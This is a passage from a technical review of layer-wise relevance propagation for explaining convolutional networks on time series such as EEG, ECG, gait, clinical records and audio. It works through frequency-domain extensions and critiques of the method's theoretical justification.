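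The timing in these maps is better supported. Xiong and colleagues divided the trials into 100-millisecond windows, ranked the windows by average relevance and replaced the signal in up to five of the top-ranked windows with each channel's mean. This lowered the probability of the correct class more than replacing random windows did. Their version of LRP was barely better than gradient × input at ranking whole sensors. Removing the top sensors first scored 0.313 with LRP, 0.303 with gradient × input and 0.057 with random rankings.

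### Level, slope or shape?

A relevance score at one moment does not show whether the signal's level, its slope, or the shape of the surrounding stretch mattered. For example, a unit that subtracts an earlier reading from a later one has an activation of 2 when the readings are 1 and then 3, and LRP-0 gives them scores of −1 and 3. If the sensor drifts down by 3, the readings become −2 and 0. The rise and the activation are unchanged, but the scores become 2 and 0, so all the relevance is now on the earlier reading. A unit that ignored the later reading and reversed the sign of the earlier one would have the same activation and the same map for these drifted readings.

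Running the network on edited recordings can distinguish these two units. Adding 1 to both readings leaves the slope detector at 2 but lowers the level detector to 1. Shuffling the readings within a stretch tests whether a unit depends on their order, and therefore on the shape of the stretch.

Strodthoff and Strodthoff (2018), in *Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks*, describe this problem in electrocardiograms (ECGs). One of the main signs of a heart attack is ST elevation, a raised stretch just after the large spike of each heartbeat. To detect it, a convolutional network has to compare the voltage before and after the spike. Strodthoff and Strodthoff warn that high scores may therefore fall on and right around the spike instead of on the raised stretch that a cardiologist would point to.

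Their network used eight ECG leads in four-second windows, from 127 patients with a heart attack and 52 healthy people. It detected 93.3% of the heart attacks and correctly classified 89.7% of the healthy recordings. They explained its output with gradient × input, which in their network differed only slightly from LRP-ε. In the two recordings they present, high scores coincided with ST elevation and other known signs, and the pattern repeated from beat to beat even when the baseline drifted. Some scores made no medical sense to them, including scores after the spike that counted against a heart attack.

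Strodthoff and Strodthoff also retrained the network from different starting weights and on different subsets of patients. The scores for ST elevation were prominent every time, but other parts of the maps changed, sometimes completely. The two recordings can't show how often the maps agree with cardiologists, because the researchers chose the most typical pattern by eye.

### Sharp maps and average maps

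A narrow peak in a map does not always mean a brief event. Winner-take-all pooling sends relevance to single positions regardless of the pattern's length, while the flat rule spreads it over the full length of a filter. Retraining the network may also change a sharp, plausible map.

Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, measured how stable relevance maps are. They recorded 57 healthy people walking barefoot 20 times each, using force plates in the floor and cameras that tracked the joints. They trained several models to identify the walker and used LRP to explain the score for the correct person. One person stood out by the vertical force at about 90% of the stride, and another by how the ankle flexed while the foot was in the air.

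The table shows results for the force measurements. Map variation is the spread of a person's relevance scores across walks and retrained models, relative to the scores' typical size.

| Model | Accuracy | Map variation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4% | 4.31 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100.0% | 0.31 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 64 units | 88.3% | 1.31 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 98.8% | 0.63 |
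| Convolutional network (CNN-A) | 99.1% | 0.30 |

The linear network identified people well, but its maps varied about 14 times as much as those of the convolutional network. The propagation rule can't have caused this, because in a linear model LRP assigns each input its value times its weight, which is exactly what the model adds up. The model itself was unstable, and random noise in the input also made its accuracy collapse much sooner than that of the other models. An erratic map can therefore be a correct explanation of an unstable model, and comparing maps across retrained copies helps to reveal this.

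These maps show what distinguished each walker from the other 56. Horst and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use these distinguishing features to plan treatment, but all the participants were healthy, so the study doesn't show that a distinctive feature is a medical problem. *Interpretable machine learning comprehensive human gait deterioration analysis* (Alharthi, 2024) applied LRP to networks that analysed the gait of patients with Parkinson's disease and of healthy people who walked while doing a mental task. The networks reached F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 98% for Parkinson's disease and about 90% for the mental task.

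Averaging maps over many recordings reduces noise, but only if each time step corresponds to the same phase in every recording. Horst and colleagues stretched every stride to 101 points, so point 90 always falls at the same phase of the stride. Without alignment, averaging blurs sharp peaks. Relevance scores of opposite sign can also cancel between patients, as they can between sensors.

Even well-aligned averages can hide differences between people. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with invented data in which one type of signal is very important for an atypical person and unimportant for everyone else, so that person can't be detected from the average. Their real data came from 22 people with insomnia, each recorded once after a sleeping drug and once after a placebo. Brain signals were the most important overall for most sleep stages, but the importance of each type of signal differed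 between people. The patterns the network had learned also varied with sex and, to a lesser extent, with the drug and age.

### The hospital early-warning network

All of these issues affect the clinical network of Lauritsen and colleagues, the most detailed application of LRP to a temporal convolutional network in the strict sense. They used the hospital records of all adult residents of four Danish municipalities from 2012 to 2017, which covered 163,050 admissions of 66,288 people. Emergency doctors chose 33 clinical parameters (27 laboratory measurements and six vital signs). They kept the number low so that doctors and engineers could discuss the explanations.

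Lauritsen and colleagues built models to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury, and tested them at several times up to 24 hours before onset. Each input contains 24 hours of readings, averaged by hour, so the network's receptive field of 31 steps spans the whole window.

| Illness | Share of admissions | AUROC at onset | AUROC 24 hours before | AUPRC at onset | AUPRC 24 hours before |
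|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Kidney injury | 0.75% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Lung injury | 1.68% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the illness above a random patient who does not. AUPRC is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds. Since these illnesses are rare, a model can have a high AUROC while most of its alarms are false. LRP produces maps for false alarms as well as true ones, so doctors would see many maps of false alarms.

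To make the maps, Lauritsen and colleagues started LRP at the illness's score just before the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They used the z+ rule inside the network and the w² rule at the input. For each patient, they plotted the ten parameters with the highest average relevance over the 24 hours. Each dot's size shows the relevance of a reading, and its color shows whether the reading was high or low compared with the whole dataset.

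For a patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76.2%, the most relevant parameters were a high breathing rate, a high pulse and low albumin, a blood protein. The relevance of breathing rate and pulse grew toward the time of prediction, although the readings did not rise. Lauritsen and colleagues take this to mean that the network gave recent values more weight, though this example covers only one patient. A causal network has fewer routes to the output from the last hours than from earlier ones, so the number of connections cannot explain the growth in relevance.

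They also averaged relevance over all patients who had each illness. In the kidney injury model, high creatinine and a low filtration rate were associated with high relevance. For lung injury, they plotted the same kinds of figures, including one for a patient with a risk of 83.8%, but did not discuss individual parameters. The population averages do not distinguish between hours, so they cannot show when a parameter mattered.

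The kidney result is reassuring but not surprising. Lauritsen and colleagues defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, and laboratories estimate the filtration rate from creatinine, so it would have been strange for the network to use neither. The definition requires a rise of 26.5 µmol/l within 48 hours, or an increase to 1.5 times the patient's baseline within a week. The 24-hour input usually doesn't include that baseline, so the network may have learned to detect high creatinine instead of rising creatinine. Its maps can't show which.

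### What these maps leave out

The z+ rule removes all negative scores from these maps. Lauritsen and colleagues chose it because leaving those scores out makes the explanations simpler. But it also means a doctor cannot see which readings, such as a normal lactate level, lowered the predicted risk of sepsis.

The w² rule does not show whether an input raised or lowered a unit. Suppose a first-layer unit has a weight of 1 for pulse and −1 for albumin, with both inputs standardized so that zero is average. The table shows the relevance that two rules assign to these inputs for two patients with the same fast pulse.

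| Pulse | Albumin | Activation | LRP-0: pulse, albumin | w²: pulse, albumin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 (low) | 5 | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 (high) | 1 | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A large dot for albumin in the sepsis map therefore shows only that the reading fed into active parts of the network. Readers use the dot's color and medical knowledge to conclude that low albumin raised the risk.

Under this rule, relevance also doesn't depend on the direction of change. A filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 detects a rise, one with weights of 1, 0 and −1 detects a fall, and one with weights of 1, 0 and 1 adds two levels. All three would split their relevance equally between the first and third hours.

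Missing measurements create another problem. Most of the 648 cells for laboratory values in the 24-hour grid contain no new measurement, because patients had an average of only 39 laboratory measurements over their entire stay, which typically lasted more than six days. The w² rule does not take a cell's value into account, so an hour in which nobody took blood can receive as much relevance as an hour with an alarming result.

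Because the w² rule ignores the input values, it does not automatically give extreme readings more relevance, as LRP-0 does. The link between high creatinine and high relevance must therefore come from the activity of the network's hidden units.

The map also depends on which score the relevance is traced back from. The predicted risk depends on the difference between the score for the illness and the score for its absence, but these maps start from the illness score alone. Scores of 3 and 1 give a risk of 88%, and so do scores of 5 and 3, but the relevance adds up to 3 in the first map and 5 in the second. A reading that lowered the risk only by raising the score for "no illness" would have no effect on the map.

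The only assessment of the explanations' quality was visual inspection by specialists in emergency medicine. Lauritsen and colleagues had also discussed results with emergency clinicians throughout development, to make sure that the models learned at least some established medical relationships. The finished maps therefore agree with medical knowledge partly because of how the models were developed. This agreement is weak evidence that the maps describe the network correctly, since a map can look plausible even when the network relies on something else. Lauritsen and colleagues suggest that future studies have clinicians rate these explanations against alternatives on a formal scale.

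*Explainable and efficient deep early warning system for cardiac arrest prediction* (Tang, Cen and Pan, 2022) used the same combination of a temporal convolutional network and deep Taylor decomposition to predict cardiac arrest. The network had an AUROC of 0.850, against 0.476 for a standard early-warning score. Guessing would achieve 0.5, so the standard score was a very weak baseline on this data.

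### Raw sound

When the pattern is a rhythm, relevance spreads over the whole recording. For example, the waveform of a voice with a pitch of 100 Hz repeats every hundredth of a second, and a network that detects the pitch depends on the spacing of the peaks rather than on any single peak.

In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to recognize either the spoken digit or the speaker's sex from raw sound waves of 8,000 samples each. The recordings came from AudioMNIST, their dataset of 30,000 spoken digits from 60 people. The relevance maps mainly marked samples with a large amplitude. The silent padding around each word received no relevance, but any rule that multiplies by the input value would give it none.

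To check whether the maps showed more than loudness, Becker and colleagues set 1% of each signal to zero and measured how well the network still recognized digits. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 77% when they zeroed the most relevant samples, to 85% when they zeroed the loudest and to 92% when they zeroed random ones. The network therefore depended more on the most relevant samples than on the loudest ones. The maps did not show which property of the sound the network used. Becker and colleagues suggest it may have been the overall outline of the wave, which zeroing random samples would leave mostly intact.

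Becker and colleagues learned more from a second network, which took spectrograms as input. These are images of how strong each frequency is over time. The network's relevance maps for classifying the speaker's sex concentrated on low frequencies, which suggested that it used the pitch of the voice and its overtones. They tested this by rescaling the frequencies of male voices to match female ones, and vice versa. The network then identified the correct sex in only 20.3% of recordings.

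### From time steps to frequencies

In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) developed DFT-LRP, which produces a frequency map from a network trained on the raw signal. Training a second network on spectrograms wouldn't explain the first, because the two may work differently. DFT-LRP uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a series of $N$ readings as a sum of waves. Wave $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the recording, and wave 0 is constant and represents the mean.

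The inverse transform adds the waves together to recover the readings. It is a linear operation, so it can serve as an extra layer in front of the network, with fixed weights that need no training. The waves become the new input, and the network's output stays the same. If wave $k$ has amplitude $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, the new layer computes

$$x_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)$$

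LRP first runs down to the readings as usual and then continues through this layer with LRP-0. Each wave gets a share of a reading's relevance in proportion to how much of the reading it supplied:

$$R_k=\frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

Vielhaben and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign for the phase and without the factor $1/\sqrt N$, but the version here is the one that follows from their definition of the transform. The waves at each time step add up to the reading, so the total relevance stays the same. The extra step uses only the finished time map and the signal, so there is no need to run the network again.

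For example, a recording with readings of 3, 1, 3 and 1 consists of a mean of 2 and a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. One unit adds up the four readings, and another uses weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 to detect the alternation.

| Unit | Activation | Relevance of the four readings | Relevance of the mean | Relevance of the alternating wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the readings | 8 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 |
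| Detects the alternation | 4 | 3, −1, 3, −1 | 0 | 4 |

The time maps of both units spread relevance over the entire recording. The frequency maps separate the units completely, because they assign all of the first unit's relevance to the mean and all of the second unit's to the rhythm.

### Readings near zero

The formula's weak point is its division by $x_n$. Suppose every reading in the example is lower by 1, so the recording is 2, 0, 2, 0. The alternation detector still has an activation of 4, and its time map is now 2, 0, 2, 0. At the second and fourth steps, the formula contains zero divided by zero, which Vielhaben and colleagues define as zero. The mean and the alternating wave then each get a relevance of 2, although the unit does not respond to the mean. The total is still correct, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

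Adding a small constant to the denominator for readings close to zero prevents extreme values but shrinks the contribution of those readings. If a reading and the constant are both 0.001, the constant halves the contribution.

The formula divides each reading's relevance by the reading, so it also requires that the relevance be the reading multiplied by some finite number, which the division then recovers. LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ meet this requirement, but the w² rule does not, because it can give a large relevance to a tiny reading. For example, a reading of 0.01 with a relevance of 1.5 would give a quotient of 150, which the formula would turn into large positive and negative scores for different waves. Applying DFT-LRP to Lauritsen and colleagues' maps would therefore be unsafe without changing the input rule.

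A program can avoid the division for rules that meet the requirement. The four-step procedure for LRP computes the needed number, called $c$ in an earlier section, just before multiplying it by the reading. In the example, $c$ is 1, −1, 1 and −1, even where the readings are zero. If the program stores these values instead of dividing, it correctly gives the mean a relevance of 0 and the alternating wave a relevance of 4.

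### What the frequency maps revealed

Vielhaben and colleagues first tried the method on artificial signals in which the network had to detect up to four known frequencies. The correct frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance with little noise and 80% with strong noise. Gradient × input and another gradient-based method did equally well when applied to the same extra layer, because the network was nearly linear.

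They then trained a network with the architecture of Becker and colleagues to recognize a speaker's sex from raw sound. The frequency maps showed a pattern that was not visible in the time maps. For male voices, relevance was highest at 99–156 Hz and in two higher bands that match overtones. For female voices, it was highest at 182–255 Hz and in one higher band. Male voices typically have a pitch of 85–155 Hz and female voices 165–255 Hz, so the network had evidently learned to use pitch.

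A second network, trained directly on the frequencies, relied mostly on the pitch itself and less on the overtones. For female voices, it also used noise at 18–20 Hz. The correlation between the two networks' frequency maps was only 0.43. This supports the point that explaining a network trained on spectrograms does not explain one trained on the raw signal.

The method also revealed a shortcut that Vielhaben and colleagues had planted. They added low-pitched noise to the training recordings of the word "zero" and to no others, and the resulting network classified 98% of recordings with this noise as "zero", whatever the speaker said. The only visible clue in the time map was some relevance in the silent parts before and after the word, but the frequency map showed relevance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

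Vielhaben and colleagues computed time and frequency relevance maps for a convolutional network that sorts heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. The time map of a normal beat highlighted the large spike, as a cardiologist would expect. In the frequency map, much of the relevance went to wave 0, the average voltage of the beat. Wave 0 had the highest relevance in 44.3% of the test beats, and they concluded that the network relied on a shortcut instead of medical features.

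That conclusion needs a direct test, because the dataset pads beats of different lengths to a fixed length. If the padding is zeros, each padded step involves dividing zero by zero, which wrongly shifted relevance to the mean in the small example. The average voltage of a padded beat also depends on the beat's duration, which can be medically meaningful. Subtracting the average from each beat and running the network again would show how much the predictions depend on the average.

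The formula for these maps multiplies by the amplitude $r_k$, which raises the relevance of strong waves. Xiong and colleagues applied DFT-LRP to their memory recordings and found that most relevance lay in slow waves, particularly those of 0.5 to 4 Hz. Slow waves are usually the strongest in brain recordings, so they would tend to receive more relevance even if the network were equally sensitive to all frequencies. Dividing each wave's relevance by its amplitude would show how much of the pattern remains.

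For signals whose frequencies change over time, such as speech, Vielhaben and colleagues divide the recording into short windows and transform each one separately, which gives a relevance map over both time and frequency. Shorter windows locate a sound more precisely in time but less precisely in frequency. On the artificial signals with little noise, 80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies with windows half the length of the recording, compared with 36% with windows a tenth of its length.

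The best kind of map depends on the task. According to *FreqRISE* (2024), the speaker's sex should show up in frequency alone, but spoken digits should require both frequency and time because the order of the sounds matters. Its method makes frequency maps by masking random sets of frequencies and measuring the effect on the output. This treats the network as a black box, so it needs no propagation rules, but it takes 10,000 masks for each recording, whereas DFT-LRP adds one step to a single backward pass.

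*Explanation Space* (2024) criticizes DFT-LRP as needlessly complex and limited to LRP. The second objection is too strong, since Vielhaben and colleagues used the same extra layer with three other explanation methods. For gradient-based methods, software can compute derivatives directly through the inverse transform, which avoids the division by $x_n$.

The results above all explain an output, but DFT-LRP can also start at a hidden unit. How much a frequency map can show about that unit depends on the unit's receptive field. Becker and colleagues' sound network has filters of length 3, each followed by max pooling in pairs, so a unit in the fourth convolutional layer covers 38 samples and one in the fifth covers 78. At 8,000 samples per second, one cycle of a 100 Hz voice takes 80 samples, so a single unit in the first five convolutional layers can respond to part of the wave but cannot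 measure its pitch.

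## Do the rules have a sound justification?

Bach and colleagues chose the first LRP rules largely by heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to give the rules a mathematical basis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Their theory shows what comparison each rule makes, but not which comparison is right.

The theory uses the first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a function at one point from its value and slopes at another. To explain an activation $f(x)$ this way, one looks for a similar recording $\tilde x$ on which the activation is zero. The difference between the two recordings at each reading, multiplied by the slope at $\tilde x$, is that reading's relevance:

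$$f(x)\approx\sum_i (x_i-\tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}$$

Taylor expansion works badly for a whole network. The search for a suitable recording is slow and may fail, and a deep network's gradients are noisy. Samek and colleagues add that some functions have almost no first-order part, such as the product of two inputs near zero, which depends on them only jointly. When Montavon and colleagues tried the method on a small network that detects handwritten digits, a large part of the relevance disappeared. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids these problems by expanding one unit at a time.

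### Expanding a single ReLU unit

Take an active unit $k$ with activation $a_k=\max(0,\sum_j a_j w_{jk}+b_k)$. The theory assumes that its relevance is its activation times a constant, $R_k=c_k a_k$. Expanding this around some reference values $\tilde a_j$ at which the unit is still active gives

$$R_k=R_k(\tilde a)+\sum_j (a_j-\tilde a_j)\,w_{jk}\,c_k$$

There is no error term because a ReLU unit is linear while it is active. Each term of the sum is one input's share of the relevance. The first term, $R_k(\tilde a)$, is relevance that no input receives, and it is zero if the reference point lies where the unit switches off.

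To find such a point, start from the actual inputs and move in some direction $v$ until the weighted sum reaches zero. The constant then cancels, and the share of input $j$ is

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} v_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The choice of direction therefore determines the propagation rule. If $v$ is the input, the formula is LRP-0, and without a bias the reference point is the origin. LRP-γ uses the same direction but multiplies the components with positive weights by $1+\gamma$. For LRP-ε, the reference point is on the line from the input to the origin, but short of the origin, at $\tilde a=\delta a$ with $\delta=\varepsilon/(a_k+\varepsilon)$.

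Position 1 of the five-step network shows where these points lie. Its readings are 1 and 3, its weights are −1 and 2, and its activation and relevance are both 5.

| Rule | Reference readings | Distance from the actual readings | Activation at the reference | Relevance of the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 0 | 3.16 | 0 | −1, 6 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.17, 0.5 | 2.64 | 0.83 | −0.83, 5 |
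| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.55, 0.27 | 2.76 | 0 | −0.45, 5.45 |
| z+ | 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0, 5 |
| Bounded input (0 to 3) | 2.25, 1.13 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.25, 3.75 |
| w² | 2, 1 | 2.24 | 0 | 1, 4 |

The reference points in the table explain some familiar behavior of the rules. The relevance that LRP-ε absorbs is the activation of 0.83 that remains at its reference point. The z+ rule gives the first reading no relevance because its reference point keeps that reading at its actual value. The w² rule gives the first reading positive relevance because the reference value is higher than the actual one, and raising this reading lowers the unit's activation.

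Samek and colleagues also use the distances to explain why LRP-0 is noisy. LRP-0 compares the data with the origin, which is far from the data, so the comparison includes differences irrelevant to the explanation. LRP-ε and LRP-γ use reference points closer to the data.

The flat rule and LRP-αβ with any setting other than α1β0 have no such derivation. The scheme that scored best on CaffeNet in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' tests uses both, so a rule can do well in practice without support from the theory.

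### Is the constant really constant?

For the unit where LRP starts, the relevance is the activation, so $c_k$ is exactly 1. If that unit is in the first convolutional layer, the entire map comes from one expansion and the only open question is the reference point. The rules are therefore easier to justify for hidden units near the input. For units higher up, the justification depends on the assumption that $c$ stays constant in every layer between the unit and the input.

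Samek and colleagues defend this assumption by induction. After a backward step with LRP-γ, a unit's relevance is again its activation times a factor. That factor depends on the activations, but only through two nested sums over many units, which dilute the effect of each activation. They therefore treat the factor as constant and repeat the argument one layer down.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that $c$ cannot be constant for all inputs, because a different input can produce a different output and so a different amount of relevance. At best, $c$ is constant in a small region around the actual input.

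For example, the final unit of the five-step network subtracts the second pooled value, 2, from the first, 5. The z+ rule gives the first value all the relevance, 3, so $c$ is 0.6. But if the first value were $p$, its relevance would be $p-2$, and $c$ would be $(p-2)/p$. This relevance reaches zero at $p=2$, not at $p=0$ as the theory assumes.

With hundreds of inputs instead of two, changing one would affect $c$ less, so the dilution argument is reasonable for small changes to single activations. It is weaker for reference points, which can be far away and usually change many activations at once.

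### A theory that allows too many maps

Even with an exact constant, the reference point is a free choice. Position 1 switches off wherever its first reading is twice its second, so the reference readings can be any $2s$ and $s$. The two shares are then $2s-1$ and $6-2s$, which always add up to 5. Most of the rules in the table correspond to a value of $s$. Setting $s=3$ gives all the relevance to the first reading, even though that reading lowered the unit. Limiting the reference readings to the range from 0 to 3 excludes $s=3$, but the first reading's share can still be anything from −1 to 2.

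Sixt and Landgraf prove two results about deep networks that make this freedom a more serious problem. If the reference points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the network's gradient times the distance from the reference input. With a reference of zero, this is gradient × input, the noisy method that the theory was meant to improve on. If the reference points move with the input, the formula also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of that movement can justify any map.

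They also show that working layer by layer does not widen the choice of reference points. The points must still lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning the set of inputs around it over which the network's gradient is constant. In a test on a three-layer network with ten inputs, LRP-γ with γ = 1 met a necessary condition for this in only 38.7% of cases, while the theory requires 100%. In 13.9% of cases, the network's output was the same at the reference point as at the input, so comparing the two could not explain the output. The test is enough to refute a general claim, but because the network had random weights, it doesn't show how far off a trained network's maps are.

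Two possible repairs also fail. Montavon and colleagues require biases of zero or below, so that the unit is off at the origin. But with a bias of −1, the origin lies inside the inactive region, where the slope is zero and there is nothing for an expansion to distribute. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the borders between regions, but each layer would add a higher order of derivative. Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave.

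The published defense is older than this critique and does not address the proofs. Samek and colleagues consider the freedom useful because it lets a researcher design a rule for each type of layer. For example, reference points with no negative values suit layers that follow a ReLU, and bounded ones suit pixels. Montavon and colleagues had already conceded that nobody can list every property a good map should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the properties missing from the list.

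This is a reasonable defense of LRP as a tool, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that the theory makes the maps trustworthy. Deep Taylor decomposition is better understood as a description of what each rule compares the data with. That description applies only to single units, not to the whole map, because each unit has its own reference point. For example, the w² rule compares the second time step with a value of 1 at position 1, but with 3.2 at position 2, whose filter also covers that step. Because filters in a temporal network overlap almost everywhere, the map as a whole usually doesn't compare the actual recording with any single alternative.

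### Conservation is not enough

Conservation can't make up for the missing constraint. For the five-step network, LRP-0 gives the map −1, 6, 0, 0, −2 and the z+ rule gives 0, 3, 0, 0, 0. Both add up to 3, but they differ on whether the first and last readings had any effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, likewise notes that LRP and two of its main competitors all preserve a total but distribute it differently.

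Montavon and colleagues give two deliberately useless examples. One spreads the total evenly over all inputs, and the other gives everything to the first input. In the five-step network, the first map would be 0.6 at every step, and the second would be 3 followed by four zeros. Both also pass the paper's stricter "consistency" test, which requires conservation and no negative scores. The LRP-0 map fails that test because it gives negative scores to inhibiting inputs. Ruling out negative scores assumes that nothing in the input counts against the result.

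The usual reply is that LRP conserves relevance at every unit and passes it only along the network's connections, which rules out both useless maps in most networks. This requirement is not enough to choose between LRP-0 and z+, because both conserve relevance locally in this example.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) propose stronger requirements. They divide a network's output into effects that each input has alone and interactions that arise only when several inputs are present. Position 1 has an interaction even though it is a single unit. Its second reading alone would produce an activation of 6, and its first alone would produce 0 because the ReLU blocks negative sums. Together they produce 5, so the interaction is −1.

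The rules differ in how they divide this −1 between the two readings. LRP-0 assigns it entirely to the first, so the readings get −1 and 6. The z+ rule assigns it entirely to the second, so they get 0 and 5. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, splits it equally, so they get −0.5 and 5.5.

Deng and colleagues require a rule to credit each input with all of its own effect, divide each interaction only among the inputs involved in it, and leave no part of an interaction unassigned. According to their formulas, the z+ rule and LRP-αβ break the second requirement, because they credit inputs that raised the output with part of the interactions among inputs that lowered it. LRP-ε treats the network as if it were linear, so its formula contains one first-order term per input and no interactions.

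That last result is less damaging to LRP than it looks. Integrated Gradients, which meets all the requirements, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. In a ReLU network without biases, the slopes are constant along the line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly the same map as LRP-0. For position 1, both give −1 and 6. The Shapley value also meets the requirements but gives a different map, so even these stricter conditions do not single out one map.

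### What zero stands for

LRP-0 gives no relevance to an input of zero. This makes sense in a hidden layer, where zero means that a unit was inactive, but in the input layer the meaning of zero depends on how the researcher scaled the data. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 and a bias of −3, and receives a sensor reading of 5. Its activation is 2, and LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 5 to the reading and −3 to the bias. Now suppose 5 is the sensor's average and the researcher subtracts it from every reading before training. The reading becomes 0, and an equivalent unit has a bias of 2, so the activation is still 2. LRP-0 now assigns a relevance of 0 to the reading and 2 to the bias.

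This matters when a normal value is informative. For example, a unit that responds to the absence of fever would have a blank relevance map for patients whose temperature was average.

The meaning of the blank map also depends on which mean the researcher subtracted. If it was the mean of the whole dataset, the network can still use a recording's level, and LRP-0 fails to show that use only for readings near the average. Subtracting each recording's own mean removes the level from the data, so a map that doesn't show it is correct.

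Samek and colleagues accept that the origin is a poor reference for deep networks. The w² and bounded-input rules can assign relevance to an average reading, but they replace zero with other reference values that most users of the relevance map will never see.

Choosing the reference explicitly is more transparent. DeepLIFT, a related method, explains the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input that the researcher supplies. In a hospital, the reference could be the patient's readings from the day before. The map would then show why the unit is more active today than yesterday, which is a clearer comparison than one with an input of zero.

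### One function, two maps

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still be built differently. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue that such networks should get the same explanation, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. LRP and DeepLIFT can violate it because they replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, which do not follow the chain rule. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this finding and warns that without implementation invariance, scores may carry information about the architecture.

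The objection applies much more strongly to the z+ rule than to LRP-0. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input as long as each denominator includes its bias, so its map then depends only on the function the network computes. If two units that each output ten times the third reading are added to the five-step network and connected to the final unit with weights of 1 and −1, they cancel on every recording and the network's output never changes. On the original recording, each of them outputs 20. LRP-0 gives them relevances of 20 and −20, which cancel again at the third time step. The z+ rule counts only the positive contributions, 5 and 20, so its map changes from 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0.6, 2.4, 0, 0. If the extra units multiplied the reading by 1,000, the third step would get more than 99% of the relevance.

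*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* applies a similar construction to an image classifier. An extra linear layer left the outputs unchanged, but under the z+ rule nearly all the relevance moved to parts of the image unconnected to the explained score.

Batch normalization causes the same problem in ordinary use, because merging it into the convolution and skipping it give different relevance maps for the same function. Here there is a reason to prefer merging, since its result equals gradient × input for the two layers together and the result of skipping does not.

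Samek and colleagues describe the dependence on structure as a trade-off for a method that is fast and avoids noisy gradients. The dependence is arguably also useful, at least for hidden units, because someone who studies a hidden unit wants to know how this particular network works, and two networks with the same output may have quite different units inside. But this argument only justifies maps that reflect real differences in how a network computes its answer. The two canceling units together have no effect, so a rule that gives them most of the relevance misrepresents both the implementation and the function. A trained network is unlikely to contain such an exact pair, but partial cancellation would distort a z+ map in the same way.

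Montavon and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two very different image networks, produced similar heatmaps. The similarity could mean that the networks rely on the same evidence, or that the heatmaps reflect the image more than the network.

### Used by the model or informative about the target?

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and another records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second recording from the first. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, meaning an input that is unrelated to the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

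The table shows the relevance of the two sensors when the signal is 2 and the model's output is therefore also 2.

| Noise | First sensor | Second sensor | LRP-0 | z+ | w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| −3 | −1 | −3 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The z+ rule seems to solve the problem when the noise is positive, but when the noise is negative it gives all the relevance to the second sensor, which contains no signal. The w² rule always divides the relevance equally. With LRP-0, the second sensor's score is the noise with its sign reversed. If the noise averages to zero over many recordings, so does this score, and the first sensor's score averages to the signal. Researchers commonly average the absolute scores when ranking sensors, which would prevent the noise from cancelling out.

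In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out what popular explanation methods do in a similar case, with two classes and two inputs that share correlated noise. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same for a range of methods, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. It also notes that the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

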